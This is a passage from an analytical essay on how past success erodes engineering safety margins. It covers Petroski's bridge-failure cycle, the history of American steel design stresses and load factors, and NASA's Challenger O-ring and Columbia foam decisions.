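On August 1, 2007, the Interstate 35W bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis collapsed, killing 13 people. It had been 37 years since the West Gate collapse, but Petroski said the next day, in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, that 2007 "might still be in the range" for the failure that the thirty-year pattern predicted for around 2000. He had not yet studied the bridge.

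The National Transportation Safety Board took about fifteen months to determine the probable cause of the I-35W bridge collapse in Minneapolis (Barben 2009, *Interstate 35W Minneapolis Bridge*). The bridge was a steel truss, and its designers had made some of its gusset plates too weak. Gusset plates are the flat pieces of steel that join the members of a truss. According to Engineers Ireland's *The I-35W highway bridge collapse*, nobody noticed the error in forty years of service, and the plates finally failed because the bridge's own weight and the load on it had increased.

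Brady reports that Petroski later excluded Minneapolis from the cycle because undersized plates were not a new type of behavior. That reason is consistent with Sibly and Walker's mechanism, but it is awkward to apply it only to later bridges, because plain mistakes also caused much of the damage at Quebec and West Gate. In an extract from his last piece on the subject, *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough*, Petroski (2016) then named Minneapolis beside Tacoma as an example of the failures that end each cycle. It is therefore unclear whether the cycle includes a failure in 2000, in 2007, or in both years.

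### Collapses since then, and the test around 2030

Two bridges with stay cables collapsed in 2018. The first was a half-finished bridge at Chirajara in Colombia, where one of the two towers gave way in January, killing at least 10 workers. A cable-stayed bridge at Kota in India had also collapsed during construction, in 2009, killing 48. Construction accidents count in Sibly and Walker's series, but the Chirajara and Kota bridges were not near the limits of their type. The whole bridge at Chirajara was 1,463 feet long, when single spans elsewhere already exceeded 3,000 feet. Kota's main span was 1,150 feet, within the range that the type's postwar developers had intended.

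The Morandi Bridge in Genoa collapsed in August 2018, killing 43 people. It was an unusual cable-stayed bridge, with concrete around its stays, but it was also 51 years old. Monash Lens' *Bridge maintenance is expensive, but delaying can be costlier* (2018) treats the collapse as part of a worldwide trend in which bridges age and traffic gets heavier while decision-makers cut inspection and maintenance. If those decision-makers were reassured by bridges that had stood for decades, the cuts could well be a case of success wearing down safety margins, but one that doesn't involve a designer extending a method too far.

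A more convincing candidate is a concrete bridge in the Pacific island nation of Palau, which Petroski left out of his 2004 and 2006 discussions of the forecast. Its 790-foot main span was a record for a concrete box girder when the bridge opened in the late 1970s. It sagged much more than its designers had expected and collapsed in 1996, after engineers had strengthened it. The collapse came 26 years after the box-girder failures, a little early for the cycle, and the bridge was nearly twenty years old. But it was at the limit of its type, and in that respect it resembles the Dee bridge more than the Minneapolis bridge does.

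Petroski expected the next test around 2030, with a cable-stayed bridge still the likeliest to fail. The past forecasts were hard to score because nobody had fixed the terms beforehand. A reasonable set would be:

- The bridge belongs to a type with a long and good record.
- It collapses during construction or within a few years of opening.
- Investigators trace the collapse to behavior that designers of that type had treated as unimportant.
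- It happens between 2028 and 2033, which is 28 to 33 years after 2000.

A collapse caused by corrosion, a ship collision or an arithmetic mistake would then not fulfill the prediction, and neither would a bridge that swayed but stayed up. Only the failure of a cable-stayed bridge would confirm Petroski's more specific forecast.

Even an eligible collapse in the predicted period would be weak evidence for the cycle. If such collapses happen at random, at a rate of 8 to 12 in 123 years, the chance of at least one in any six-year period is between 32% and 44%. A collapse in the predicted period would therefore at most roughly triple the odds that the cycle is real. A miss would do more to undermine the cycle, because it would be the second under these criteria.

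### The mechanism without the clock

Sibly and Walker's mechanism does not depend on the thirty-year interval. According to *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs*, another chapter of Petroski's *Design Paradigms*, Sibly found that each collapse he studied came when spans were getting longer, bridges were getting more slender, engineers were growing more confident in their analysis or factors of safety were falling. Usually more than one of these was happening. An engineer can look for these signs in any year. How long a type of bridge goes without a disaster would then depend on how fast designers extend it and how they respond to the first warnings, which would help explain why cantilevers went 17 years and suspension bridges 57.

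The same signs also appear in bridges that don't fail. The Forth Bridge doubled the spans of earlier cantilevers and is still standing. Cable-stayed spans grew from about 1,500 feet in the 1980s to more than 3,000 by 2006, with more slender decks and plenty of warnings, and the collapse Petroski expected has not happened. The signs may be good reasons to test a design more carefully, but Sibly and Walker started from accidents, so their study could not show how often designers had gone just as far without one.

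## Steel building codes: margins lowered on measured evidence

Engineers have raised the stress they permit in the steel beams of American buildings by about two-thirds since 1890, and failures have stayed rare. This makes the buildings a useful comparison with the bridges that fell.

### The case for cutting

Surplus strength costs money that could buy more safety elsewhere. The Department of Commerce's *Recommended Building Code Requirements for Working Stresses in Building Materials* (1926) argued that permitting higher stresses would save enough on one or two large buildings to pay for a year of proper building inspection in a medium-sized city.

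Steel also has to carry itself. Suppose outside loads put a force *P* on a member and the permitted stress is *s*. The structure's own weight uses up part of that stress, *w*, and thickening every member doesn't reduce *w*, because the weight grows in step with the steel. The area of steel needed is then

*P* / (*s* − *w*)

Raising the allowable stress, *s*, from 16,000 to 18,000 pounds per square inch saves about 11% of the steel in a low building, where the stress from the structure's own weight, *w*, is small. On a long bridge where *w* is 10,000, it saves 25%. A heavier structure also needs stronger foundations and is subject to larger forces in an earthquake.

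Finally, a margin may cover uncertainty that no longer exists. If designers add steel because its quality varies, and the mills then learn to make it uniform, the steel added for that reason is no longer needed. Theodore Cooper made a similar argument about the loads on the Quebec Bridge, so cutting a margin on these grounds requires evidence that the uncertainty has really shrunk.

### From 16,000 to 20,000 pounds per square inch

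In the early twentieth century, most American engineers allowed a tensile stress of 16,000 pounds per square inch in steel. The Commerce Department's committee thought earlier engineers had set this figure at a quarter of steel's breaking strength. Turneaure (1927), in *Unit Stresses*, traced it largely to railroad bridges and complained of its "undue influence" on other structures. According to *Unit Working Stresses in Reinforced Concrete* (1927), the average designer had accepted it for so long that he no longer saw it as a matter of judgment.

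The factor of four was misleading because steel yields at roughly half its breaking strength, so the factor against yielding was below 2. The table draws mainly on *History of Steel Beam Design*, a 1977 paper by Galambos, an engineer who later led much of the work on new rules.

| Source of rule | Permitted bending stress (lb per sq in) | Minimum yield stress (lb per sq in) | Factor of safety against yielding |
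|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, 1890 | 14,300 | 28,600 | 2.00 |
| Handbook, 1918 | 16,000 | 27,500 | 1.72 |
| Specification, 1923 | 18,000 | 30,000 | 1.67 |
| Specification, 1936 | 20,000 | 33,000 | 1.65 |
| Specification, 1963, most beams | 21,600 | 36,000 | 1.67 |
| Specification, 1963, "compact" beams | 23,800 | 36,000 | 1.52 |

The specifications came from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), a trade body for the companies that cut and assemble structural steel. It had a commercial interest in making steel buildings cheaper, so it gave the 1923 specification to a committee of five professors, engineers and architects. One member, Milo Ketchum, had used an allowable stress of 16,000 pounds per square inch in his handbook, but the committee chose 18,000. The higher figure applied only if competent engineers designed the building and supervised the work, inspectors kept out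 defective steel, and the workmanship was good. AISC's *Steel Construction* (1927) reprints these conditions.

The Commerce Department's committee endorsed a working stress of 18,000 pounds per square inch in 1926. Steelmakers had largely replaced the Bessemer process with the open-hearth furnace, which gave a more uniform product. Workshops did less damage to the steel, and engineers could calculate stresses more accurately. Such improvements could justify a higher stress, but the committee had few measurements to back them. The breaking strength that buyers specified had fallen over the previous twenty years, and tests had found weaker metal near the corners where a beam's web meets its flanges. The committee relied heavily on more than 250 reviews of its draft and on the fact that over 40 cities had more or less adopted the new stress.

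It also cited the "satisfactory results" of the old stresses, but only as a reason to keep using them for steel that nobody had shown to meet the standard. Unlike Cooper at Quebec, it set a lower limit for compression than for tension, allowing only 14,000 pounds per square inch in short columns, because a column buckles suddenly while a bar in tension stretches first.

The weakest part of the committee's case was its reliance on inspection. The committee admitted that few cities had any means of keeping incompetent people from designing buildings, and it urged cities that adopted the higher stresses to hire more inspectors. But a city could easily adopt the higher stresses for the savings and not hire the inspectors.

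A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers had already given qualified support to an allowable stress of 20,000 psi, which the Commerce Department's committee rejected as unwise for general use. New York City still used 16,000 psi in 1929, according to AISC's *In the Beginning* (2004), but AISC adopted 20,000 psi in 1936. Galambos explained in 1977 that after thirteen years it had become apparent that the factor of safety was too high, and he put its fall at 1.83 to 1.65. This sounds a lot like success wearing down a safety margin.

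The cut in the factor of safety was probably much smaller than Galambos's figure of 1.83 implies, because that figure assumes that steel in 1923 had a minimum yield stress of 33,000 psi. In slides for a later lecture, published by AISC (2016), he gave 30,000 psi for the years before 1936, and the Commerce Department's report gives the same figure. If 30,000 psi is right, the specified steel became 10% stronger in 1936 while the permitted stress rose by 11%, so the factor of safety hardly changed.

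### Strength beyond the first yielding

The next large change, in 1961, rested on much better evidence. When a beam bends, its top and bottom edges yield first, while the steel nearer the middle can still carry more load. One common size of beam starts to yield at about 88% of the bending that would make its whole cross-section yield. A beam that runs over several supports has a further reserve of strength, because a section that has yielded passes additional load to sections that have not.

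A beam can use this reserve only if it doesn't buckle first. Researchers at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania tested beams and frames to find out how thick the flanges and webs had to be, and how closely builders had to brace the beams, to prevent buckling. AISC then raised the permitted stress from 60% to 66% of the yield stress for "compact" beams, meaning those that met these limits. This lowered the factor of safety against first yielding to 1.52, but for the beam just described, the factor against yielding through its full depth was still about 1.7.

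Lehigh's tests also showed that the thin web of a plate girder can keep carrying load after it buckles, and AISC let designers count on this too. Britain's Merrison committee later refused a similar allowance for the stiffened plates of box girders, but AISC had test results for the type of member it was regulating.

Galambos designed the same two-span beam under the 1923 and 1976 rules and found that the 1976 version needed about half as much steel. Raising the permitted stress from 18,000 to 23,800 pounds per square inch would by itself save at most about a quarter of the steel. Much of the remaining saving came from better rules for sideways buckling, a wider choice of rolled shapes, and design methods that counted the strength a beam still has after it starts to yield.

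### Separate factors for loads and strengths

A single factor of safety treats every uncertainty alike, although engineers know a floor's own weight far better than they know how many people will stand on it. In 1986 AISC published an alternative called load and resistance factor design. For a beam carrying dead load *D* and live load *L*, with a calculated strength *R*, its basic requirement is

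0.9*R* ≥ 1.2*D* + 1.6*L*

The 0.9 allows for a beam that is weaker than calculated, and the other two numbers allow for loads that are heavier than expected. Together they give an overall factor of 1.67 if the live load is three times the dead load, but this falls to 1.44 if the dead load is three times the live load, because the total load is then less uncertain. The old rule for the Monongahela and Thebes bridges had already allowed less stress from trains than from the bridge's own weight.

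Engineers added data. *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (Galambos, 1981) lists the figures for beams that run over more than one span. In 41 tests, these beams carried an average of 1.06 times the predicted load, with a standard deviation of 7%. The steel's yield stress averaged 1.05 times the specified minimum, with a standard deviation of 10%. Dimensions matched the handbook on average but varied by 5%. Multiplying the averages gives a typical strength of 1.11 times the calculated one, and taking the square root of the sum of the three squared spreads gives a combined spread of 13%. Dead loads averaged 5% more than designers assumed and varied by 10%. The heaviest live load in fifty years matched the code's figure on average but varied by 25%.

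These numbers give a reliability index, here in a version that uses the ratio of strength to load instead of the gap between them:

ln(average strength ÷ average load) / √(*V*ᵣ² + *V*q²)

*V*ᵣ and *V*q are the spreads of strength and load, each as a fraction of its average. Galambos applied it to a beam with two 28-foot spans. The usual method in AISC's 1978 specification required a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot. An alternative method in the same specification and a draft of the new rules both required only 50 pounds per foot.

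| | 62-pound beam | 50-pound beam |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength ÷ average load | 2.47 | 1.73 |
| Combined spread | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Reliability index | 5.3 | 3.2 |

Galambos printed 5.6 and 3.5 because he multiplied by 1.17, where his data give 1.11. The gap between the beams is the same either way. Two methods that the same code approved had produced very different margins, and nobody could have seen this from the factors of safety alone.

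A hundred beams of each weight would very probably all survive fifty years of use, so their service records would look identical. An engineer can use measured loads and strengths to work out how much margin remains, which a count of survivals mostly doesn't show.

### Choosing the target

Engineers looked to what they were already building to decide how reliable a building ought to be, because the measurements could not show this. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), by Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues, set out common load factors for steel, concrete, timber and other materials. The team had calculated the reliability index implied by existing codes for each material, and found that under gravity loads it was most often about 3.0.

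AISC's *Load and Resistance Factor Design Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (1986) based its reliability targets on designs made under the 1978 rules. Typical beams designed by those rules had a reliability index of about 3, and typical connectors, such as bolts and welds, had one of 4 to 5. AISC therefore aimed for 3.0 for members and 4.5 for connections, which engineers expect to be stronger than the members they join. For members, it accepted 2.5 when the loads included wind and 1.75 when they included earthquakes, in line with earlier codes.

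On a bell curve, an index of 3.0 means about one chance in 740 of reaching the limit, and 4.5 means about one in 300,000. AISC cautioned that engineers often don't know the true shape of the curve, so the index is better for comparing designs than for predicting failures. Reaching the limit may also mean only that a beam has yielded, not that a building has collapsed. AISC's factors explicitly exclude gross error and negligence.

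This procedure is called calibration, and it relies on past success. If the buildings of the 1970s were stronger than they needed to be, or less safe than they looked, the new rules repeated the error. The preface of AISC's 1986 specification lists "past successful usage" first among its bases, and AISC's *Specification for Structural Steel Buildings* (2016) still does. The 2005 edition also kept a method with a single factor of safety. Galambos (2006) explains that AISC set this factor to match the newer method when the live load is three times the dead load. For beams the factor is 1.67, the same as for most beams in 1963.

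But AISC used the record mainly to decide what average level of safety to keep, and used measurements to decide which parts could be lighter. This is more cautious than treating every year without a collapse as a reason for another cut.

Bruce Ellingwood, who led the work on load factors, reviewed its results two decades later in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. He considered structural failures rare and reported that the load factors had needed only minor changes. But he gave no failure rate, and a low rate would be only weak evidence for a reliability index of 3.0. Failures also influenced the new rules. Ellingwood mentioned several disasters that exposed gaps in the old codes, and a federal inquiry into the snow and rain before the 1978 collapse of an arena roof in Hartford, Connecticut.

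### The welds at Northridge

On January 17, 1994, an earthquake struck the Northridge area of Los Angeles. Engineers later found cracked joints, often hidden behind fireproofing and wall finishes, in more than a hundred steel-framed buildings. None of these buildings collapsed, but the joints had failed in a way their designers thought they had ruled out.

The frames had no diagonal bracing and relied on stiff welded joints between beams and columns. In a severe earthquake, the beams were supposed to bend permanently near their ends, absorbing energy while the welds held. Instead, many welds cracked, some before the beams had yielded noticeably. Investigators found that the weld metal was often brittle and that welders had left steel backing strips in place, which created notches where cracks could start. The beams were also much larger than most of those in the tests engineers had relied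 on to judge the joint safe.

Better measurements of ordinary strength would not have exposed the problem. In Galambos's data, the tensile strength of weld metal varied by only 4%, compared with 11% for structural steel. But tensile strength is the stress needed to pull a sound sample apart. It is a poor guide to how easily a crack will spread from a notch, which depends on toughness. Steel that was stronger than specified even increased the risk, because a stronger beam can pull harder on its welds before it yields.

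Engineers had designed most of the damaged buildings under older rules, so Northridge did not directly test load and resistance factor design. Although the new method set a higher target for connections than for members, the calculations behind that target, like the older rules, did not account for cracks running from notches. The good record of the welded joints did not show that they could withstand such strong shaking, because few of them had been through it.

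After the earthquake, researchers tested full-size joints and developed new ones. AISC's *Seismic Provisions for Structural Steel Buildings* (2022) adopts a set of "prequalified" connections, designs that have passed such tests. Engineers may use each design without further testing only for beams within set size limits.

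## The Space Shuttle's booster joints and the theory of fine-tuning

By the 1960s AISC had test results to support cutting its safety margins. NASA had much weaker evidence about the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, and it came to rely on the safe return of earlier flights. On January 28, 1986, burning gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle Challenger's boosters. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken used the accident to explain how organizations wear down their safety margins.

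### A joint that opened under pressure

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in Utah, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and shipped them to Florida in segments. Workers there joined the segments by fitting a tongue (the tang) on the rim of the upper one into a groove (the clevis) on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed this "field joint." The secondary ring was a backup for the primary. Putty kept hot gas away from both.

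Thiokol adapted the joint from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how the two joints differed. In the Titan, tightly fitting insulation kept most of the gas away from a single O-ring. Thiokol's joint had two rings, which had to take the full pressure with only putty in front of them. Thiokol also lengthened the tang to make room for the second ring, so the tang bent more easily. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Marshall center, the pressure inside the new motor was a third higher than in the Titan's. The Titan's record was therefore poor evidence for the new joint, much as the Forth Bridge's success was poor evidence for the chords of the Quebec Bridge.

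The designers expected pressure to push the tang and clevis together, squeezing the rings. In 1977 engineers filled a casing with water at one and a half times the motor's pressure, and the two parts bent away from each other instead. The casing wall was thinner than the joint, so it bulged more and pried the joint open by up to 0.052 inches, and both rings leaked.

Thiokol pointed out that the rings had survived most of the test's 20 cycles of pressure and concluded that the joint was sound. Two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, disagreed. They warned in January 1978 that a leak could be catastrophic, and a year later they called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable." Marshall's managers added thin metal shims to tighten the joint but kept the design, mainly because full-size motors kept firing on the test stand without leaking. But engineers had crawled through those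 motors after assembly and filled any holes in the putty, which they did not do for motors that flew. In 1980 a review committee recommended more tests, including firings at temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. NASA did not carry them out before the first flight.

So the joint, like the Tay and West Gate bridges, already had less margin than its designers intended before any shuttle flew. NASA later made further cuts mostly by loosening its standard for acceptable damage.

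### From no erosion to "acceptable erosion"

After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. They blamed a hole in the putty. Tests the next year convinced Marshall's managers that Ray and Miller had been right to doubt the secondary ring, and in December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the joint as a part with a backup. But the document that made this change also contained an argument that the joint was reliable, based on five flights, eight test firings and the Titan. Most engineers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the secondary ring would nearly always work, because gas would push it into place before the joint opened.

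On the tenth flight, in February 1984, gas eroded the primary O-rings in two field joints and one nozzle joint. Marshall calculated that erosion on the next flight could reach at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. A Marshall review board recommended flying, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion." The original standard had allowed no erosion, while the new one left a gap of only about 6% between the worst erosion engineers expected and the amount they had tested.

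Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later explained that once NASA expected the O-rings to erode, "it was no longer considered an anomaly." On January 15, 1986, at the meeting that cleared Challenger to fly, he reported no anomalies on the previous mission, although gas had eroded O-rings in both a field joint and a nozzle joint.

### Five changes in ten months

Between April 1983 and February 1984, NASA and Thiokol also changed the boosters and the way they tested the joints.

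| Change | First flown | Reason | Likely effect on the joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinner, lighter casing | April 1983 | Heavier payloads | Opens wider |
| Higher motor pressure | August 1983 | More thrust | Opens wider, more heat on the rings |
| New putty | August 1983 | Maker of the old putty stopped producing it | Less protection from heat |
| Leak test raised from 50 to 100 lb per sq in | November 1983 | Old test could miss a faulty ring | More holes in the putty |
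| Leak test on field joints raised to 200 lb per sq in | February 1984 | Putty was still interfering with the test | Still more holes |

In a leak test, workers pumped nitrogen between the two rings and checked whether the pressure held. At 50 pounds per square inch, the putty could hold the gas by itself and hide a faulty ring. Higher pressure tested the ring properly but blew holes in the putty. In flight, these holes directed jets of hot gas at small sections of the ring.

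Nozzle joints were damaged on 12% of flights after leak tests at 50 pounds per square inch, 56% after tests at 100 and 88% after tests at 200. Field joints were damaged on one of the first nine flights and, judging by the overall tally in *The Challenger Accident*, on six of the next fifteen. The chapter first links this rise to the leak test but later says that temperature affected field joints and test pressure did not. The flight data alone can't separate the effect of test pressure from the effects of the casing, thrust and putty, which changed at nearly the same time.

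Only the lighter casing and the higher pressure traded safety margin for better performance. NASA had to change the putty, and engineers raised the test pressure to make flights safer.

### The cold launches

In January 1985 a shuttle took off after three nights at about 20°F, with its O-rings at 53°F. Gas got past primary rings in two field joints and, for the first time, damaged a secondary ring in one of them. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that cold made the rubber harder and slower to fill the gap as the joint opened. But they still considered the joints "acceptable for flight." They thought such cold was unlikely to happen again, and they took the secondary ring's survival as proof that the joint had a backup.

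On a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas eroded the secondary ring as well. In July Marshall barred further launches until engineers fixed the nozzle joint or verified that it was safe, but Mulloy waived this restriction for six flights in a row, including Challenger's last. Thiokol was also testing how well a secondary ring could stay in contact with the metal as a gap opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

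On the evening of January 27, 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch was 29°F. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. Marshall's managers saw no link between cold and damage, because gas had also leaked past an O-ring at 75°F. George Hardy, the senior Marshall engineer on the call, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not overrule the company. Thiokol's executives then conferred in private, and one told the vice president for engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." The company withdrew its objection.

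Nobody had compared temperatures across all 24 earlier flights. All four launches below 63°F had damage in field joints, compared with three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21)

or about 1 in 300. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because an analyst might have tried several other explanations before temperature. It was still a good reason to wait for warmer weather.

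### Does success raise the odds or lower them?

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, consider three theories about what a run of successes means for the next attempt:

- Success leaves the odds unchanged, as with tosses of a coin.
- Success lowers the odds, because people become complacent.
- Success raises the odds, because people learn and correct faults.

NASA's shuttle losses are consistent with a constant risk on each flight. After a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in 2003, Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* pointed out that two losses in 113 flights is about what one would expect at the 2% failure rate of the most reliable rockets. At a constant 2%, the chance of the first 24 flights all surviving is about 62%.

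NASA's managers acted as if past success made further success more likely, and they had some evidence. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines, 13 of them in the first half of that time. If the failure rate had stayed the same, the chance of three or fewer failures in the second half would have been only about 1%. Managers extended this kind of confidence to the whole shuttle. After four flights NASA declared it "operational," meaning that the test phase was over, and in 1985 Marshall's director told a review meeting, "we are maturing."

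Observers who know that the next launch failed look back for what went wrong, find decisions that now seem complacent, and conclude that past success lowered the odds of another success. Starbuck and Milliken explain how the same history can also lead managers to believe that success raises those odds. Managers who think a machine has become safer may load it more heavily, fly it more often or check it less, which can make it more dangerous.

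### How surplus becomes savings

Starbuck and Milliken call these repeated adjustments fine-tuning, and they attribute it partly to a conflict between the goals of engineers and managers. An engineer who is unsure how a part will behave makes it stronger or adds a backup. A manager has to meet budgets and deadlines, and after the part has worked several times, the extra strength looks like something the organization could cut. Neither has to be reckless, since both are doing their jobs and trying to learn from experience.

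Thiokol's contract probably made the conflict worse. It rewarded cost savings and timely delivery with up to 14% of the contract's value, and a good safety record with at most 1%. To ask NASA for extra money to fix the joint, Thiokol would also have had to admit that its design had failed. But the contract imposed a large penalty for a major accident, so Thiokol had no financial reason to accept a launch it expected to fail.

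Each adjustment is also an experiment, but usually a badly controlled one. An engineer testing how a lighter casing affected the joint would change only the casing, but NASA changed five things in ten months. A safe flight after several changes seems to confirm them all, even if one of them made the joint worse and the flight succeeded by luck. Damage is also hard to interpret. Thiokol took the secondary ring's survival in January 1985 as evidence that the backup worked, but it could equally have been evidence that the joint had almost failed.

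People also get used to what they see, which Starbuck and Milliken call acclimatization. They see the benefits of each adjustment immediately and can explain away most signs of harm. Starbuck and Milliken therefore argue that fine-tuning "continues until a serious failure occurs."

This is probably too strong. In July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 steel casing segments with a lip that would keep the joint from opening. It had also scheduled a test of a similar joint for February 13, 1986, sixteen days after Challenger was lost. So the damage to the rings had persuaded Marshall to restore some margin before anyone died. But the new joints were more than two years away, and NASA kept flying the old ones.

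### Erosion as a warning

Feynman thought it was a mistake to treat the undamaged part of a ring as a safety margin. In January 1985 gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and in a laboratory test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep. Officials called this "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

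A factor of safety also requires an estimate of the load, and nobody could predict how strong the next jet of gas would be. Thiokol had a formula for erosion, but some measured values were twice what the formula predicted. Doubling Marshall's 1984 limit of 0.090 inches gives 0.180 inches, far more than the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived in the laboratory. Marshall meant its limit as a worst case, so the limit may already have allowed for some of this uncertainty.

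Feynman found that NASA had also loosened its rules for the main engines. NASA originally allowed an engine to run for a certain time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. It later applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. Engineers then found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The rule implied a limit of half that, about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375 and argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. Later tests found cracks after 1,150 seconds. Feynman acknowledged that cracks might grow slowly enough for a flight to be safe, and three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades. He objected that NASA did not know how reliably the cracks would grow that slowly.

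### Normalization of deviance

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) concluded that the launch was "a mistake, not misconduct." She had started with the usual explanation, that managers broke safety rules under schedule pressure, but abandoned it after studying NASA's records in the National Archives. The engineers who objected on January 27 had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with damaged rings. Managers who thought the morning was unsafe could also have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F, though this was still colder than Thiokol advised.

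Vaughan calls the process that led to this mistake the normalization of deviance. A group sees something its own rules count as a warning, analyzes it and decides it is acceptable. That decision becomes the standard for judging the next case. She considers the first acceptance of erosion the critical decision, because every later one built on it.

The pattern of damage made each decision easier. When flights without erosion followed a flight with eroded rings, engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The cold of January 1985 seemed like a freak event. By the middle of that year, erosion was so regular that they took it as a sign they understood the joint.

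In Starbuck and Milliken's fine-tuning, somebody gives up margin to gain something, such as a heavier payload, while in Vaughan's normalization a precedent is enough for the margin to shrink. The lighter casing is a good example of fine-tuning, but the acceptance of erosion fits Vaughan's account better. Schedule pressure still matters in her account, because it left little time for tests that might have shown why the rings were eroding.

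Vaughan also says that managers followed every NASA rule for launch decisions, which is harder to accept. The Rogers Commission criticized Marshall for not telling senior officials about the July launch bar and the waivers. *The Challenger Accident* partly defends Marshall on the grounds that in 1983 NASA had stopped requiring the center to report many problems with its own hardware. But the new rules still required reports on parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, which included the joints.

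The same chapter disputes the Rogers Commission's view that poor communication was the main cause. It argues that Marshall's managers passed on good news because they believed it. If so, better reporting might not have helped much, since senior officials would have received the same mistaken judgment in more detail.

### Columbia's foam strikes

NASA flew 87 more missions safely before it lost Columbia and its crew of seven on February 1, 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable evidence.

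The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) closely compares the foam strikes with the O-ring problem. NASA had expected to replace some heat-resistant tiles after each flight, so it came to treat foam damage as routine maintenance. It labeled the strikes "in-family," or within past experience. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

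Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so its agreement with her is not independent support for her theory. The board's report states that NASA first rated the booster joint as having no backup and later relaxed the rating. But according to both the Rogers Commission and the Marshall history, NASA first rated the joint as having a backup and later withdrew that rating. This means NASA became more cautious in its paperwork but not in its decisions.

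The board also criticized Feynman, who had compared flying with eroded rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The board replied that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because a person playing roulette knows that death may be close. This fairly describes how most managers saw the risk. But Feynman's main point, about what a safe flight can prove, was just as valid before the accident. Some engineers saw the danger at the time. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring expert, warned his managers of a "catastrophe of the highest order."

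The foam is a weaker example of fine-tuning than the boosters. NASA accepted damage that its own design rules prohibited, as Vaughan's theory would predict, but the board described no series of changes that traded protection against foam for lower cost or more payload. It also found no record of engineers growing more alarmed, as they had before Challenger.

Columbia shows how easily an organization can repeat the process after a disaster. NASA's *Lessons Learned from Challenger* (1988) warned that organizations forget lessons as managers and systems change. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, gives more weight to decisions by Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders than to forgetting. NASA never gave its new safety office the independent authority the Rogers Commission had recommended, and budget cuts later undid some of the improvements it had made.

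Even after its successes, NASA halted shuttle flights, sometimes for months, over cracks in a fuel duct and other faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle. It tolerated O-ring erosion and foam strikes because their danger was less obvious and the shuttle kept surviving them. The theory that success simply breeds complacency doesn't explain why NASA treated these faults differently.

### Prediction and hindsight

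Starbuck and Milliken warn that people who know how events turned out can easily pick out the mistakes that led there. Decisions that look foolish after a disaster might have looked efficient if nothing had gone wrong. Their own theory has this problem, and so does Rasmussen's.

*Spacemen behaving badly*, a Times Higher Education review of Vaughan's book, makes a similar objection. It asks what mistake in 1996 might explain a future collapse of the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge is still standing, but someone could already point to its modest margin against twisting in the wind, which would seem like an obvious warning if the bridge fell.

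Much of the shuttle evidence dates from before the accident, which makes it better than most explanations after the fact. In its reviews, Marshall accepted erosion in writing and repeatedly cited earlier flights as a reason. Mulloy later said the launch had carried "essentially the same risk" as every flight since the first erosion. None of the bridge failures has such a long written record of people citing past success to justify less caution. The failure mode was also known, since engineers had seen the joint open in 1977. The safe flights therefore provided some evidence about that failure mode, but mostly in warm weather.

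The claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is much harder to test because, like Petroski's warning about paring down designs indefinitely, it has no time limit. It could be wrong only if an organization stopped cutting margins without a disaster, and the shuttle's engines come close to an example. NASA had loosened the rules on cracked turbine blades much as it had loosened the rules on O-rings. But engineers then reshaped the blades, hardened their surfaces and insulated them from sudden heat, and the new blades had not cracked by the time Feynman wrote. All three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight.

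A more useful version of the theory would predict that failure is more likely when people repeatedly make small cuts to safety margins, reclassify damage as normal, and cite safe outcomes as the reason. As with the signs that Sibly found before bridge collapses, researchers would have to check how often these signs appear in projects that never fail.

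## Studies that count successes as well as failures

Petroski, Sibly and Walker, and Starbuck and Milliken all started from disasters, so they could not show how often people cut a safety margin without causing a disaster.

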